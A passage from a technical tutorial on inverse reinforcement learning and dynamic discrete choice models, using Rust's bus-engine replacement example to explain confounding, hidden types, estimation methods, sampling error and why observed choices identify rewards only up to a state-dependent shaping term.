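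An analyst who finds that the timetable changed can add it to the state. The model must then include the probability that Zurcher assigned to such a change. If he never expected one, the analyst can treat the period under each timetable as a separate problem. If he did, his earlier choices already reflect that expectation, as firms' investment reflects the tax credits they expect in Lucas's example.

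### Hidden causes of both choices and outcomes

Re-solving a model requires knowing what each action would do, even in cases where the person chose a different one. The data only show what followed the action the person chose. If a hidden variable affects both the choice and what happens next, which statisticians call confounding, the effects estimated from these data can be wrong.

Suppose a person with diabetes takes extra insulin before large meals but does not record every meal. In the records, large doses would often come before high blood glucose. An analyst estimating transition probabilities from them could conclude that insulin does little to lower glucose, or even raises it. The model might describe the person's routine accurately but be dangerously wrong about what would happen if the person skipped a dose.

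The analyst cannot test directly for a variable that nobody recorded. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) points out that one part of the problem can be tested indirectly. If hidden causes depend only on the recent past, the observed data should too, and the test by Shi and colleagues can check that. However, passing the test does not rule out confounding. If unrecorded meals were unrelated from one hour to the next, the observed data could satisfy the Markov property and still mislead the analyst about insulin's effect.

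Better evidence comes from variation in the action that is unrelated to the hidden cause. Random assignment provides such variation, and so does an instrument that affects the outcome only by changing the action. For example, if a faulty pump sometimes delivered the wrong dose at random, we could learn the effect of insulin from the hours when it did.

### Hidden differences between people

Lasting differences between people can look like an effect of the past, even if nothing about a person changes. Suppose half of a population works each year with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, whatever they did the year before. An analyst sees each person's work history but not which half they belong to.

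In any year, 45 per cent of the population are workers from the first half and 5 per cent are workers from the second. Of everyone who worked last year, the share working this year is

$$\frac{0.45\times0.9+0.05\times0.1}{0.45+0.05}=0.82$$

The same calculation gives 18 per cent for people who did not work last year. An analyst who assumed that everyone was alike would infer a utility penalty for switching between work and non-work. In a softmax model where the penalty is the same in both directions, each switch would reduce utility by $\log(0.82/0.18)$, or about 1.5 times the scale of the shocks.

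Now suppose a government programme puts everyone to work for one year. Because everyone will have worked the previous year, the analyst predicts that 82 per cent will work in the year after the programme, then 70 per cent, then 63 per cent, as the effect fades. Over time, the predicted gain adds up to nearly 0.9 extra years of work per person. In fact, the share working falls straight back to 50 per cent, and the programme has no lasting effect.

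The one-type model fits the year-to-year pattern perfectly but fails when a third year of data is added. It predicts that 82 per cent of people who worked last year will work this year, whether or not they worked the year before. In the data, the share is 89 per cent among those who worked in both of the last two years and only 50 per cent among those who worked last year but not the year before. This gap does not by itself show why the model is wrong, since a habit that takes two years to form could produce a similar one.

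Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, fitted a model of household demand for cola, a storable good, with up to ten hidden types of household in each of three income groups. Ignoring these types understated the response of purchases to cola's price by up to 85 per cent, and the compensation households would need to be as well off after a soda tax as before it by up to 90 per cent. Chen and colleagues also cite Keane and Wolpin's (1997) study of young men's careers, in which differences the researchers could not observe accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in lifetime utility.

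### Estimating hidden types

The standard remedy is to assume that the population contains a few types, each with its own rewards. If type $m$ makes up a share $\mu_m$ of the population and has policy $\pi_m$, then, leaving aside how people's starting states differ by type, the probability of a sequence of choices in the observed states is

$$\sum_m \mu_m\prod_t \pi_m(a_t|s_t)$$

The analyst can estimate the shares and the policies by expectation-maximisation. The analyst starts with a guess about each type and uses it to work out how likely each person is to belong to each type. In the example, a history of working, not working and then working again has probability 0.081 for the first type and 0.009 for the second, so a person with that history has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the first. The analyst then re-estimates each type's behaviour, weighting each person by their probability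 of belonging to that type, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

*Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) develops a version of this method for MDPs that also lets people move between types according to a Markov chain. This version could represent a worker whose health changes from year to year but is not recorded.

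These methods need several observations of each person. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) argued in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* that three periods can be enough. This holds in a simple case where all types have the same transition probabilities, if observed conditions, such as wages, vary enough and affect the types' choices differently. They argued that six periods are enough if past choices also have a direct effect.

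Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found that the six-period argument does not establish which choice probabilities belong to the same type. In the example, suppose an analyst works out that, among people who worked last year, one type works this year with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The analyst finds the same two probabilities among people who did not work last year. If one type has probability 0.9 in both cases and the other has 0.1 in both, the population consists of steady workers and steady non-workers. If each type has 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, it consists of people who tend to keep doing the same thing and people who tend to alternate.

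Higgins and Jochmans closed the gap by using the links between successive states, and showed that four periods are enough if the types differ sufficiently, as they do in the example. If behaviour depends on the last two periods instead of one, five periods are enough. With a yes-or-no variable such as work, their method can separate at most two types from four years of data and four from six years.

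Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that their results on what-if questions apply to each type separately if the analyst can recover each type's choice and transition probabilities in this way.

### When an organisation acts as one decision maker

The bus study models Harold Zurcher's decisions, but the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company owned the buses and paid the bills. An MDP fitted to an organisation's decisions recovers the rewards of whoever made them. Those rewards may include the organisation's costs, but only to the extent that the decision maker cared about them.

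Suppose a company's head office pays for new engines while the maintenance department pays for repairs. A superintendent protecting the department's budget would replace engines early, and an analyst might infer that new engines are cheap or old ones very costly to run. The superintendent might not respond at all to a rise in engine prices, but could behave very differently if the head office moved the cost of engines to the department's budget, even though the company's total costs had not changed. Galiani and Pantano describe a separate group of models for such cases, called principal-agent models, in which an owner designs the pay of a manager or worker whose effort is hard to observe. Analysts can test such a model using changes in pay contracts, ideally ones made for reasons unrelated to the staff's behaviour.

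Decisions by several people raise a different problem. Economists have studied it most closely in households. In what they call collective models, a couple reaches an outcome that neither could improve without making the other worse off. Such a couple can often be modelled as one decision maker with the reward

$$r(s,a)=w\,r_1(s,a)+(1-w)\,r_2(s,a)$$

where $w$ reflects the first partner's influence. This works for a what-if question as long as the change leaves $w$ alone. Paying a child benefit to the mother instead of the father might change who has more say, and then the old reward would no longer apply. Other models allow couples to reach outcomes that are worse for both than some alternative. No single reward need describe their choices, so the analyst has to model two decision makers. The same distinction applies to a board of directors or two departments that compete for a budget.

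An organisation's decision maker can also change. If Zurcher had retired halfway through the data and his successor had replaced engines much earlier, a model fitted to the whole period would mix two policies, much as the one-type model mixes two groups of workers. The analyst can check for this by comparing decisions at the same mileage before and after a change of staff. If the decisions barely differ, the company's procedures probably matter more than the person. Otherwise, the model should include who was in charge, and the analyst has to state who will be in charge when making a forecast.

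Finally, treating each bus as a separate problem assumes that the buses share no limited resources. A referee of Rust's paper pointed out that the company had a limited number of service bays, so Zurcher might have to delay several replacements at once. Rust thought this mattered less than his assumption about the shocks. It would matter more under a much heavier timetable, because more engines would need replacing and the bays might be full every month.

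### Rivals who respond

A wheat farmer can treat the market price as part of the environment because no single farm has much effect on it, but an airline deciding whether to enter a route cannot treat its main competitor that way. If a subsidy made the airline more likely to enter, the competitor might become more likely to leave, and the transition probabilities estimated before the subsidy would then be wrong.

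Economists model such cases as dynamic games. The usual solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's policy depends only on the current state and its own taste shocks. To answer a what-if question, the analyst has to re-solve all the firms' problems together, and there may be several equilibria.

Rivals also make rewards harder to infer. Suppose a firm earns 10 if its rival stays out of a market and nothing if the rival enters, which happens half the time. When the firm decides, it expects to earn 5, so it would make the same choices as a firm that earns 5 whatever the rival does. If a policy change raised the rival's chance of entering to 90 per cent, the first firm would expect only 1, while the second would still expect 5.

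To tell the two apart, the analyst needs data from settings where the rival behaves differently but the firm's rewards are the same. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, worked out how many. With $M$ states, $B$ possible combinations of rivals' actions, a known discount factor and no restrictions on the rewards, the analyst needs at least

$$\left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil$$

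different rival policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. With two states and one rival who either enters or stays out, that makes three. The analyst also needs at least two settings with different transition probabilities. Even then, the data determine the rewards only up to a constant. That is enough to find the firm's best response to any given rival policy, but not its total profit. Assuming that only the number of active rivals matters, for example, can reduce the requirements.

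Even when these requirements are met, the answer may be very imprecise, because the rival policies can differ too little to be useful. Liu and Lin studied how Southwest's presence affects American Airlines' rewards on 241 US air routes served by both airlines. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the observations. Even for the most precisely estimated part of this effect, the range of plausible values was about six times as wide as the whole observed range of American's behaviour. Narrowing it to that width would take roughly 35 times as much information.

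## Fitting the model and computing an answer

A bus whose engine is either new or old is enough to show each step from past records to a forecast. The bus has an old engine next period if the owner keeps the current one, and a new engine if the owner replaces it. Keeping costs 0 when the engine is new and 1 when it is old, and replacing costs 2 in either state. The discount factor is 0.9. The taste shocks are Gumbel draws with mean zero and unit scale.

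Solving the soft Bellman equation by iteration gives a value of about −4.04 for a bus with a new engine and −4.74 for one with an old engine. The owner replaces a new engine 20.3 per cent of the time and an old one 40.9 per cent of the time. (Few real owners would replace so many new engines, but the shocks here are large compared with the costs.)

An analyst has to start with a record of states and choices, without knowing what it costs to keep an engine. Suppose the analyst wants to know what the owner would do if a replacement cost 3 instead of 2.

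### From choices to rewards

The analyst first estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each next state followed each state and action. In this example, a kept engine is always old next period and a replaced one is always new, so the analyst can skip this step. In larger models, many combinations occur too rarely to count separately, so the analyst has to pool them. Rust, for example, used the same three probabilities at every mileage.

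The analyst next estimates the choice probabilities. With two states, the analyst can use the share of new-engine periods in which the owner replaced the engine, and the same share for old-engine periods. That would not work for Rust's data, because 60 replacements spread over 90 mileage bins leave at least 30 bins with none. Analysts usually fit a smooth curve or a machine-learning classifier instead, which uses data from similar states to estimate each probability.

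The softmax rule then turns probabilities into differences in value. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives the log-odds inversion:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$$

Keeping a new engine is worth $\log(0.797/0.203)=1.37$ more to the owner than replacing it. For an old engine, the difference is $\log(0.591/0.409)=0.37$. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that choice probabilities also determine these differences under other known shock distributions, though the formula changes.

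These differences combine this period's reward with everything that follows. To separate the two, the analyst needs a normalisation. Suppose that invoices show that a replacement costs 2 whatever the state of the old engine. By the softmax rule, the value of a state equals the value of replacing minus the logarithm of the probability of replacing. Replacing has the same cost and leads to the same next state from both states, so its value cancels when we subtract one state's value from the other's:

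$$V(\text{new})-V(\text{old})=\log\frac{0.409}{0.203}=0.70$$

An owner who keeps the engine will have an old one next period instead of a new one, which lowers the discounted value by $0.9\times0.70=0.63$. Since keeping a new engine is still worth 1.37 more overall than replacing it, its reward this period must be $1.37+0.63=2.00$ higher. Replacing has a reward of −2, so keeping a new engine has a reward of 0. For an old engine the gap is $0.37+0.63=1.00$, so keeping it has a reward of −1, and these rewards match the costs we started with.

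The same method works when the values do not cancel so neatly. Kang sets out the general version, in which the analyst knows the reward of one reference action $a_0$ in every state and solves

$$V(s)=r(s,a_0)-\log\pi(a_0|s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a_0)\,V(s')$$

This equation contains no unknown rewards and is linear in $V$, so it is easier to solve than the soft Bellman equation. The log-odds then give $Q$ for the other actions, and subtracting the discounted future value from $Q$ leaves the reward. This reward depends on the normalisation. If the analyst had assumed a different replacement cost, the same two probabilities would have produced different costs of keeping an engine, as the next section shows.

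### Changing the price and re-solving

The analyst now sets the cost of replacement to 3, leaves everything else alone and re-solves the model. Writing $d$ for $V(\text{new})-V(\text{old})$, the soft Bellman equation reduces to

$$d=\log\big(1+e^{3-0.9d}\big)-\log\big(1+e^{2-0.9d}\big)$$

Putting the old value of 0.70 into the right-hand side gives 0.86. Repeating this with each new value gives 0.84 and then 0.85, where it settles. Keeping a new engine is now worth $3-0.9\times0.85=2.24$ more than replacing it, and keeping an old one is worth 1.24 more. By the softmax rule, the owner replaces a new engine about 10 per cent of the time and an old one about 22 per cent.

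Copying the old policy would miss this response, because the copy consists of two numbers, 20 and 41 per cent, that don't depend on the price. In the long run, an owner with the old policy replaces the engine in 34 per cent of periods, while the re-solved model predicts 20 per cent. A supplier who relied on the copy would therefore stock about 70 per cent too many engines.

When engines cost more, having a new one is worth more too, so the gap $d$ rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and offsets part of the price increase. Adding 1 to each log-odds because replacing costs 1 more leaves out this offset and overstates the response, giving replacement probabilities of 9 and 20 per cent.

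Copying works well when conditions stay the same. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, trained programs to imitate experts in three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft. Simple copying did about as well as their method, which also has to satisfy part of the Bellman equation. But when they estimated rewards from 1,000 simulated bus histories, the estimates from copying were off by 72 per cent on average, compared with 0.5 per cent for their method.

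### Carrying sampling error through to the answer

So far the analyst has known the choice probabilities exactly. Suppose instead that the analyst estimates them from records of 1,000 periods, about 339 with a new engine and 661 with an old one. The estimates will differ somewhat from the true probabilities, so the forecast will differ somewhat from the one the true probabilities would give.

One way to measure this is to change each estimated probability slightly, repeat the calculation and see how far the forecast moves. Combining these sensitivities with the usual margins of error for the two probabilities gives a 95 per cent interval for the forecast. At the higher price, the interval is about 8 to 12 per cent for a new engine and 20 to 26 per cent for an old one. With four times as much data, the intervals would be about half as wide.

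The bootstrap is often simpler in larger models. The analyst draws a new sample of buses at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and reruns every step from the transition probabilities to the forecast. The spread of the forecasts over several hundred samples shows the sampling error. Drawing whole buses rather than single months matters because the months of one bus may be related.

Neither method is reliable with flexible machine-learning estimates without further work. These estimates smooth out some real variation to reduce noise, which can bias the answer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* develops a correction that estimates this bias from the answer's sensitivity to small errors in the choice and transition probabilities, then removes it. The correction can be used, for example, when estimating the value a person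 would obtain after re-optimising with fewer actions available. The theory requires every action to have at least some minimum probability in every state.

All of these intervals cover only sampling error. They take the normalisation, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks as given, so a narrow interval does not mean that those assumptions are right.

### Rust's nested fixed-point method

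In the two-state example, the analyst could calculate the rewards directly from the choice probabilities. Rust instead assumed a formula for the reward with a few unknown parameters. For each trial set of parameters, the computer solves the Bellman equation and calculates how probable Zurcher's actual choices would have been. It then adjusts the parameters and repeats until it finds those that make the choices most probable. The method is called nested fixed point because the computer fully solves the Bellman equation within each step of the search.

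This makes good use of scarce data because the 60 replacements only have to determine a few parameters, and the formula then gives values for mileages at which Zurcher never replaced an engine. If the formula is right, no other method using the same data is more precise in large samples. But a wrong formula can make the estimates wrong at every mileage, including those with plenty of data.

The other difficulty is computing time. Rust's model has 90 states, but adding two more variables with 90 values each would raise that to 729,000, and the computer would have to solve the larger problem for every trial set of parameters. Solving also takes longer when decision makers are more patient. Simple iteration takes about 130 rounds to shrink the initial error by a factor of a million with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 138,000 with Rust's 0.9999, although faster algorithms exist.

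### The Hotz-Miller choice-probability method

Hotz and Miller's method starts from the observed choice probabilities, as in the two-state example. The analyst again has a formula for the reward with unknown parameters. The computer calculates the value of the policy that people actually followed, rather than finding the best policy for each trial set of parameters. This requires solving only one set of linear equations. The computer then checks whether the observed choices are consistent with that value.

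If the reward is a sum of known variables multiplied by unknown parameters, the computer can solve the linear equations for each variable in advance and reuse the solutions throughout the search. Otherwise it has to solve a new set for each trial. Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that economists often overlook this. A neural network is not a sum of this kind, so using one to represent the reward removes most of the method's speed advantage.

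The method also depends heavily on the first step, because it needs a choice probability for every state the person might reach, and logarithms magnify errors in small probabilities. If an owner replaced one new engine in 100, the log-odds of keeping would be 4.6, but one more replacement by chance would lower them to 3.9. That difference of 0.7 is as large as the gap in value between a new and an old engine in the example. With no replacements, the log-odds would be infinite.

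Both this method and Rust's need transition probabilities too. With many variables in the state, estimating these can take more data than anyone has.

### Recent machine-learning estimators

Oğuz and Bray's own method makes it practical to use a neural network for the reward. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the reward in each state multiplied by the discounted number of visits to it. The visits depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward, so the computer can calculate a limited set of weighted visit counts once, then evaluate any trial network by multiplication and addition.

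They tested their method on a simulated grocery store that decides how much stock to order, with about 1.07 million observations and an irregular cost of holding stock. In a version with 5,400 states, the preparation and one search took about 15 minutes. Rust's method and the Hotz-Miller method each averaged about five days per search, and about 60 per cent of their searches reached a seven-day limit.

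Speed matters because a search with a neural network often ends at a poor solution. In the smaller, 540-state version, 85 per cent of the new method's searches ended with an error at least 50 per cent larger than that of its best search with the same settings. For Rust's method the figure was 81 per cent. Oğuz and Bray therefore recommend at least 21 searches from different starting points. The best estimates from every method except one explained at least 95 per cent of the variation in the true cost, but Oğuz and Bray chose the best estimates by comparing them with the true cost. An analyst with real data would have to choose by how well each estimate fits the data, and might choose a different one. The new method still needs a list of all the states and an estimate of the transition probabilities.

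GLADIUS, a method by Kang and colleagues, trains a neural network to predict $Q$ directly, without estimating transition probabilities. Training penalises the network for predicting the wrong choices and for violating the Bellman equation at a reference action whose reward the analyst knows. The Bellman equation uses the average value of the next state, but the data show only one next state for each decision, determined partly by chance. Squaring the errors without correcting for this would push the network towards making all next states look equally valuable. GLADIUS therefore trains a second network to predict the average, and uses it to remove the effect of chance.

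The method can handle far more variables than older ones. When Kang and colleagues added 100 irrelevant variables to a simulated bus problem, creating too many states for Rust's method to list, the new method's average error in the rewards was about 11 per cent. Its guarantees hold only if its networks can represent the true $Q$ and meet certain technical conditions during training. To re-solve the model, the analyst still needs to know how states would change under the new conditions.

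*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents GenPQR, a method that splits reward estimation into two standard tasks, classification and regression. A classifier estimates the choice probabilities, and their logarithm serves as a provisional reward. A series of regressions then estimates the future value needed to convert this into the reward that satisfies the normalisation. The analyst can use existing software for each task. However, errors in the classifier carry over into the reward, and the error bound grows when some choice probabilities are close to zero.

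The choice of reference action matters as well. DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method, learns future values only from periods in which the person took the reference action. In simulations with 2,500 histories, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut those periods from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while that of GenPQR, which learns from all the actions, stayed below 0.5.

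### States that people rarely visit

A change in conditions can lead people into states that hardly appear in the data. In the two-state example, an old engine has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being kept through ten consecutive decisions at the original replacement price, but about an 8 per cent chance when replacement costs 3. The example assumes that an old engine always costs 1 to keep. If very old engines cost much more, the original data would show little sign of it, but the forecast would be wrong for a substantial part of the fleet.

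Kang and colleagues' bus simulation shows how an estimator can do well on average and still have this problem. The true cost of keeping an engine equals its mileage. Their tabulated data have 7,994 observations at mileage 1, but only eight at mileage 7, one at mileage 8 and none at 9 or 10. GLADIUS estimated the cost almost perfectly at mileage 1, but at mileage 10 it gave 9.36 instead of 10. Rust's method gave 10.12, because the researchers had specified that costs rise in a straight line.

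With 1,000 histories, GLADIUS nevertheless had a lower average error than Rust's method, 0.52 per cent against 0.71 per cent. The average weights the error at each mileage by how often the bus was at that mileage, so errors at high mileages barely affect it. If engines became much more expensive, buses would spend more time at high mileages. A forecast based on GLADIUS would then understate the cost of keeping old engines and would probably predict too few replacements.

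A straight line is no safer when the analyst is only guessing that costs are linear. Real operating costs might rise steeply once an engine passes a certain age, and a line fitted to younger engines would miss that. Before relying on a forecast, the analyst can count how often the re-solved model visits each state and compare this with the number of observations there. If the forecast depends on states with little data, the analyst can re-solve the model with several cost curves that fit the observed choices about equally well but differ in those states. The spread of the forecasts shows how much the answer depends on the assumed shape.

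## Why observed choices do not reveal the rewards

In the two-state bus example, the analyst could work out the cost of keeping an engine only because invoices showed that a replacement always cost 2. Without the invoices, infinitely many combinations of costs would explain the owner's choices equally well.

### Counting rewards and probabilities

A model with $A$ actions and $X$ states has $AX$ rewards, one for each action in each state. The data provide only $(A-1)X$ independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, this leaves $X$ numbers undetermined, one for each state.

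The two-state example has four rewards and two independent probabilities. Rust's model of Zurcher's buses, with 90 mileage bins and two actions, has 180 rewards and 90 independent probabilities. In both cases there are too few probabilities to determine the rewards, so the analyst has to add other facts or assumptions. In the two-state example, the two missing numbers, the cost of replacing a new engine and the cost of replacing an old one, came from the invoices.

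### Which rewards explain the same choices

Counting shows how much is missing, and a theorem shows exactly which reward functions the data cannot tell apart. Suppose the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the distribution of the taste shocks are known. Then two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same choice probabilities exactly when some function $f$ of the state satisfies

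$$r_2(s,a)=r_1(s,a)+f(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,f(s')$$

for every state and action.

The formula can be read as a scheme that pays the decision maker $f(s)$ for being in state $s$, but charges for the expected payment one period in advance. A payment of 1 next period is worth $\beta$ today, so a charge of $\beta$ today cancels it. Over the whole future, only the first payment, $f(s_0)$, remains. The decision maker cannot change the state they start in, so the scheme gives them no reason to act differently.

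In the bus example, let $f(\text{new})=0$ and $f(\text{old})=1$. The owner now receives 1 in every period that starts with an old engine. They also pay 0.9 whenever they keep an engine, because a kept engine is always old next period. Adding these amounts to the original costs gives a rival model:

- Keeping an engine costs 0.9, whether it is new or old.
- Replacing an engine costs 2 if it is new and 1 if it is old.

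In the original model, the owner replaces old engines more often because they are expensive to run. In the rival model, old engines cost no more to run than new ones but are cheaper to replace, perhaps because the supplier gives a discount for trading them in. Both models predict that the owner replaces 20.3 per cent of new engines and 40.9 per cent of old ones.

### Proving the theorem

To show that such rewards always lead to the same choices, start with the formula for $r_2$ and guess that the new values are $V_2(s)=V_1(s)+f(s)$. The value of each action is then

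$$Q_2(s,a)=r_2(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\big[V_1(s')+f(s')\big]=Q_1(s,a)+f(s)$$

because the two terms containing $\beta f(s')$ cancel. Every action in state $s$ gains the same amount, $f(s)$, so the smoothed maximum also rises by $f(s)$. This confirms the guess, since the soft Bellman equation has only one solution. The softmax rule depends only on differences between actions, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

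The other direction is also short. With shocks of unit scale, the softmax rule implies that $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a|s)$. Any reward function that explains the choices must therefore satisfy

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

If two reward functions lead to the same choice probabilities, subtracting one version of this equation from the other gives the theorem's formula, with $f=V_2-V_1$.

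Cao and colleagues show that the analyst can put any value for each state into this equation, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed choices. Setting every value to zero gives $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$, the reward that fits any data. The observed choices therefore contain no information about how much the decision maker values each state. In the rival bus model, a bus with a new engine is still worth −4.04, but one with an old engine is worth −3.74 instead of −4.74, so the owner would rather have the bus with the old engine.

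### Where the theorem came from

Economists and computer scientists reached this result separately. Rust showed in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (1994) that choices do not in general identify the rewards. Magnac and Thesmar showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) how much the analyst has to assume to identify them. Once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the decision maker's present and future payoffs from one reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data.

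In machine learning, Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced the function $f$ in 1999 to give machines extra rewards during training without changing which policy was best. They proved that rewards of this form do this whatever the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a softmax decision maker with known transition probabilities, no other change to the rewards leaves the choices the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to states and actions measured on continuous scales, and adds that the rewards can take any values in situations that never occur.

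The ambiguity is even greater without taste shocks or an entropy bonus. If the decision maker always takes a best action, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

### Two forecasts from the same choices

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the analyst's goal. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that training a machine to imitate an expert does not necessarily require the expert's true reward. An analyst does need the true reward to learn what a person is trying to achieve, and may need it to predict what the person would do under new conditions.

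Suppose that replacing an engine becomes 50 per cent more expensive. In the original model, the cost rises from 2 to 3, the case already solved, and the probability of replacing an old engine falls from 41 to about 22 per cent. In the rival model, the cost rises from 2 to 3 for a new engine but only from 1 to 1.5 for an old one, and the probability of replacing an old engine falls only to about 30 per cent. In the long run, the rival model predicts about a quarter more replacements than the original.

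If the cost instead rises by a flat amount of 1, both models predict 22 per cent. A flat increase changes the rewards by the same amount in both models, so the difference between them still has the form in the theorem. The percentage increase adds 1 to the cost of replacing an old engine in the original model but only 0.5 in the rival. The next section gives a general test for whether a question has the same answer in every model that fits.

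Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply such a test to Rust's problem. They find that if replacement costs can vary with mileage, Zurcher's observed choices do not determine how he would respond to a percentage increase in those costs.

### Why setting a reward to zero is not harmless

The most common way to choose one reward function from the family is to set the reward of one action to zero in every state. This normalisation comes from models of one-off choices, where it is harmless. In those models $\beta$ is zero, so the theorem reduces to $r_2(s,a)=r_1(s,a)+f(s)$. The rewards of all actions in a state then shift by the same amount, so setting one of them to zero does not change the differences between them.

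Magnac and Thesmar show that this reasoning fails when the future matters. In the original bus model, the reward this period is 1 higher for keeping an old engine than for replacing it. In the rival model, it is only 0.1 higher. The difference varies between models because raising every reward in one state by the same amount makes that state more attractive to reach. This does not affect the choice made in that state, but it does affect earlier choices, so the analyst has to change other rewards to keep matching the data.

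An analyst without invoices might set either the reward for keeping an engine or the reward for replacing one to zero. The table compares the two resulting models with the original and rival models. All four explain the owner's choices perfectly.

| Model | Keep new | Keep old | Replace new | Replace old | Old engines replaced if replacing costs 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 22% |
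| Rival | −0.9 | −0.9 | −2 | −1 | 30% |
| Keeping set to zero | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 38% |
| Replacing set to zero | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 41% |

In the last model, replacing an engine costs nothing, so a 50 per cent increase adds nothing to the cost and the model predicts no change. The third model is the rival with 0.9 added to every reward. Adding the same constant to every reward never affects the choices, but it changes the amount that a percentage applies to. If the cost of replacement instead rises by a flat 1, all four models predict 22 per cent.

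Setting a reference action's reward to zero does not limit which patterns of choices the model can fit, so Kang calls it "a normalization, not a restriction". But if the answer to a what-if question depends on that zero, the zero is an assumption about real costs. Abbring and Daljord (2018) also set one action's reward to zero in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, but warn that this may affect the model's answers to what-if questions.

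Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how this can mislead a government that wants to subsidise new firms. In their simulated market, a firm pays an entry cost when it starts, pays a fixed cost in each period it operates, and receives a scrap value when it closes. Researchers rarely have data on entry costs or scrap values, so they usually set one of the three amounts to zero.

If researchers set the fixed cost to zero, operating looks very profitable, so the estimated entry cost and scrap value must be high to explain why firms stay out or close. A subsidy that pays a percentage of the entry cost then looks more generous than it is, and the model overpredicts how often firms would enter and leave. If researchers set the scrap value to zero, entering looks less attractive, so the estimated entry cost must be low or even negative to explain why firms enter. Cutting a negative cost by a percentage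 makes entry less attractive, so the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar problem in real data on American farmland. Paul Scott had modelled how landowners decide whether to plant crops, setting some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi's team added resale prices to measure the value of owning land in each state, and these prices were inconsistent with Scott's zeros. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But when the cost of replanting crops rose, as it might under a fertiliser tax, they predicted changes in opposite directions.

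Other normalisations have the same limitation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* lets the analyst fix the average reward in each state under a reference policy, instead of the reward of a single action. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one reward function from the family. Each rule gives the analyst a single reward function to estimate, but no evidence that it is the true one.

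Rust's assumptions were easier to defend because they were about the garage's costs, so someone with access to the company's accounts could check whether they were reasonable. He assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to operate. In the two-state example, the first assumption makes $f(\text{new})$ and $f(\text{old})$ equal, which rules out the rival model. The second then rules out adding a constant to every reward.

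### Rewards that depend only on the state

Machine-learning researchers often assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action, as Ng and Russell did in 2000 in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. This assumption might suit a model of a traveller who cares about reaching a destination but not about which way they turn at each junction. It leaves only $X$ rewards to find, so there are at least as many independent probabilities as unknowns.

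However, the assumption may contradict the data. If the reward is the same for every action, any preference between two actions must come from where they lead. Cao and colleagues show that a reward of this kind can explain the choices only if some set of values satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=\beta\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,b)\big]V(s')$$

for every state and every pair of actions. In the bus example, keeping an engine always leads to an old one and replacing it always leads to a new one. The right-hand side is therefore $0.9\,[V(\text{old})-V(\text{new})]$ whichever engine the bus has now. But the left-hand side is 1.37 for a new engine and 0.37 for an old one, so no reward that depends only on the state can explain the owner's choices.

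Even when such a reward exists, there may be more than one. Choices do not reveal the reward for something the decision maker cannot influence, just as the bus company's choices do not reveal the cost of a cold month.

Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for choices to determine the reward, up to a constant, when each action has only one possible outcome. They call two states linked if the decision maker can reach either one from the same starting state by choosing different actions. The condition is that a chain of such links connects all the states. It fails, for example, if summers and winters always alternate, because the decision maker's actions cannot change which season comes next.

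Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to separate the reward from $f$ automatically. It trains a policy to imitate an expert while training a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Kang shows that, when each action has only one possible outcome and training succeeds perfectly, the analyst can recover only the logarithms of the expert's choice probabilities from the classifier, and could have estimated these directly. To recover the reward as well, the analyst has to assume that it depends only on the state and that the states are sufficiently connected.

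### Why choices do not reveal the discount factor

So far, the analyst has known that the discount factor is 0.9. Magnac and Thesmar's result implies that choices do not reveal the discount factor either, because for every discount factor, some set of rewards fits the observed choices perfectly.

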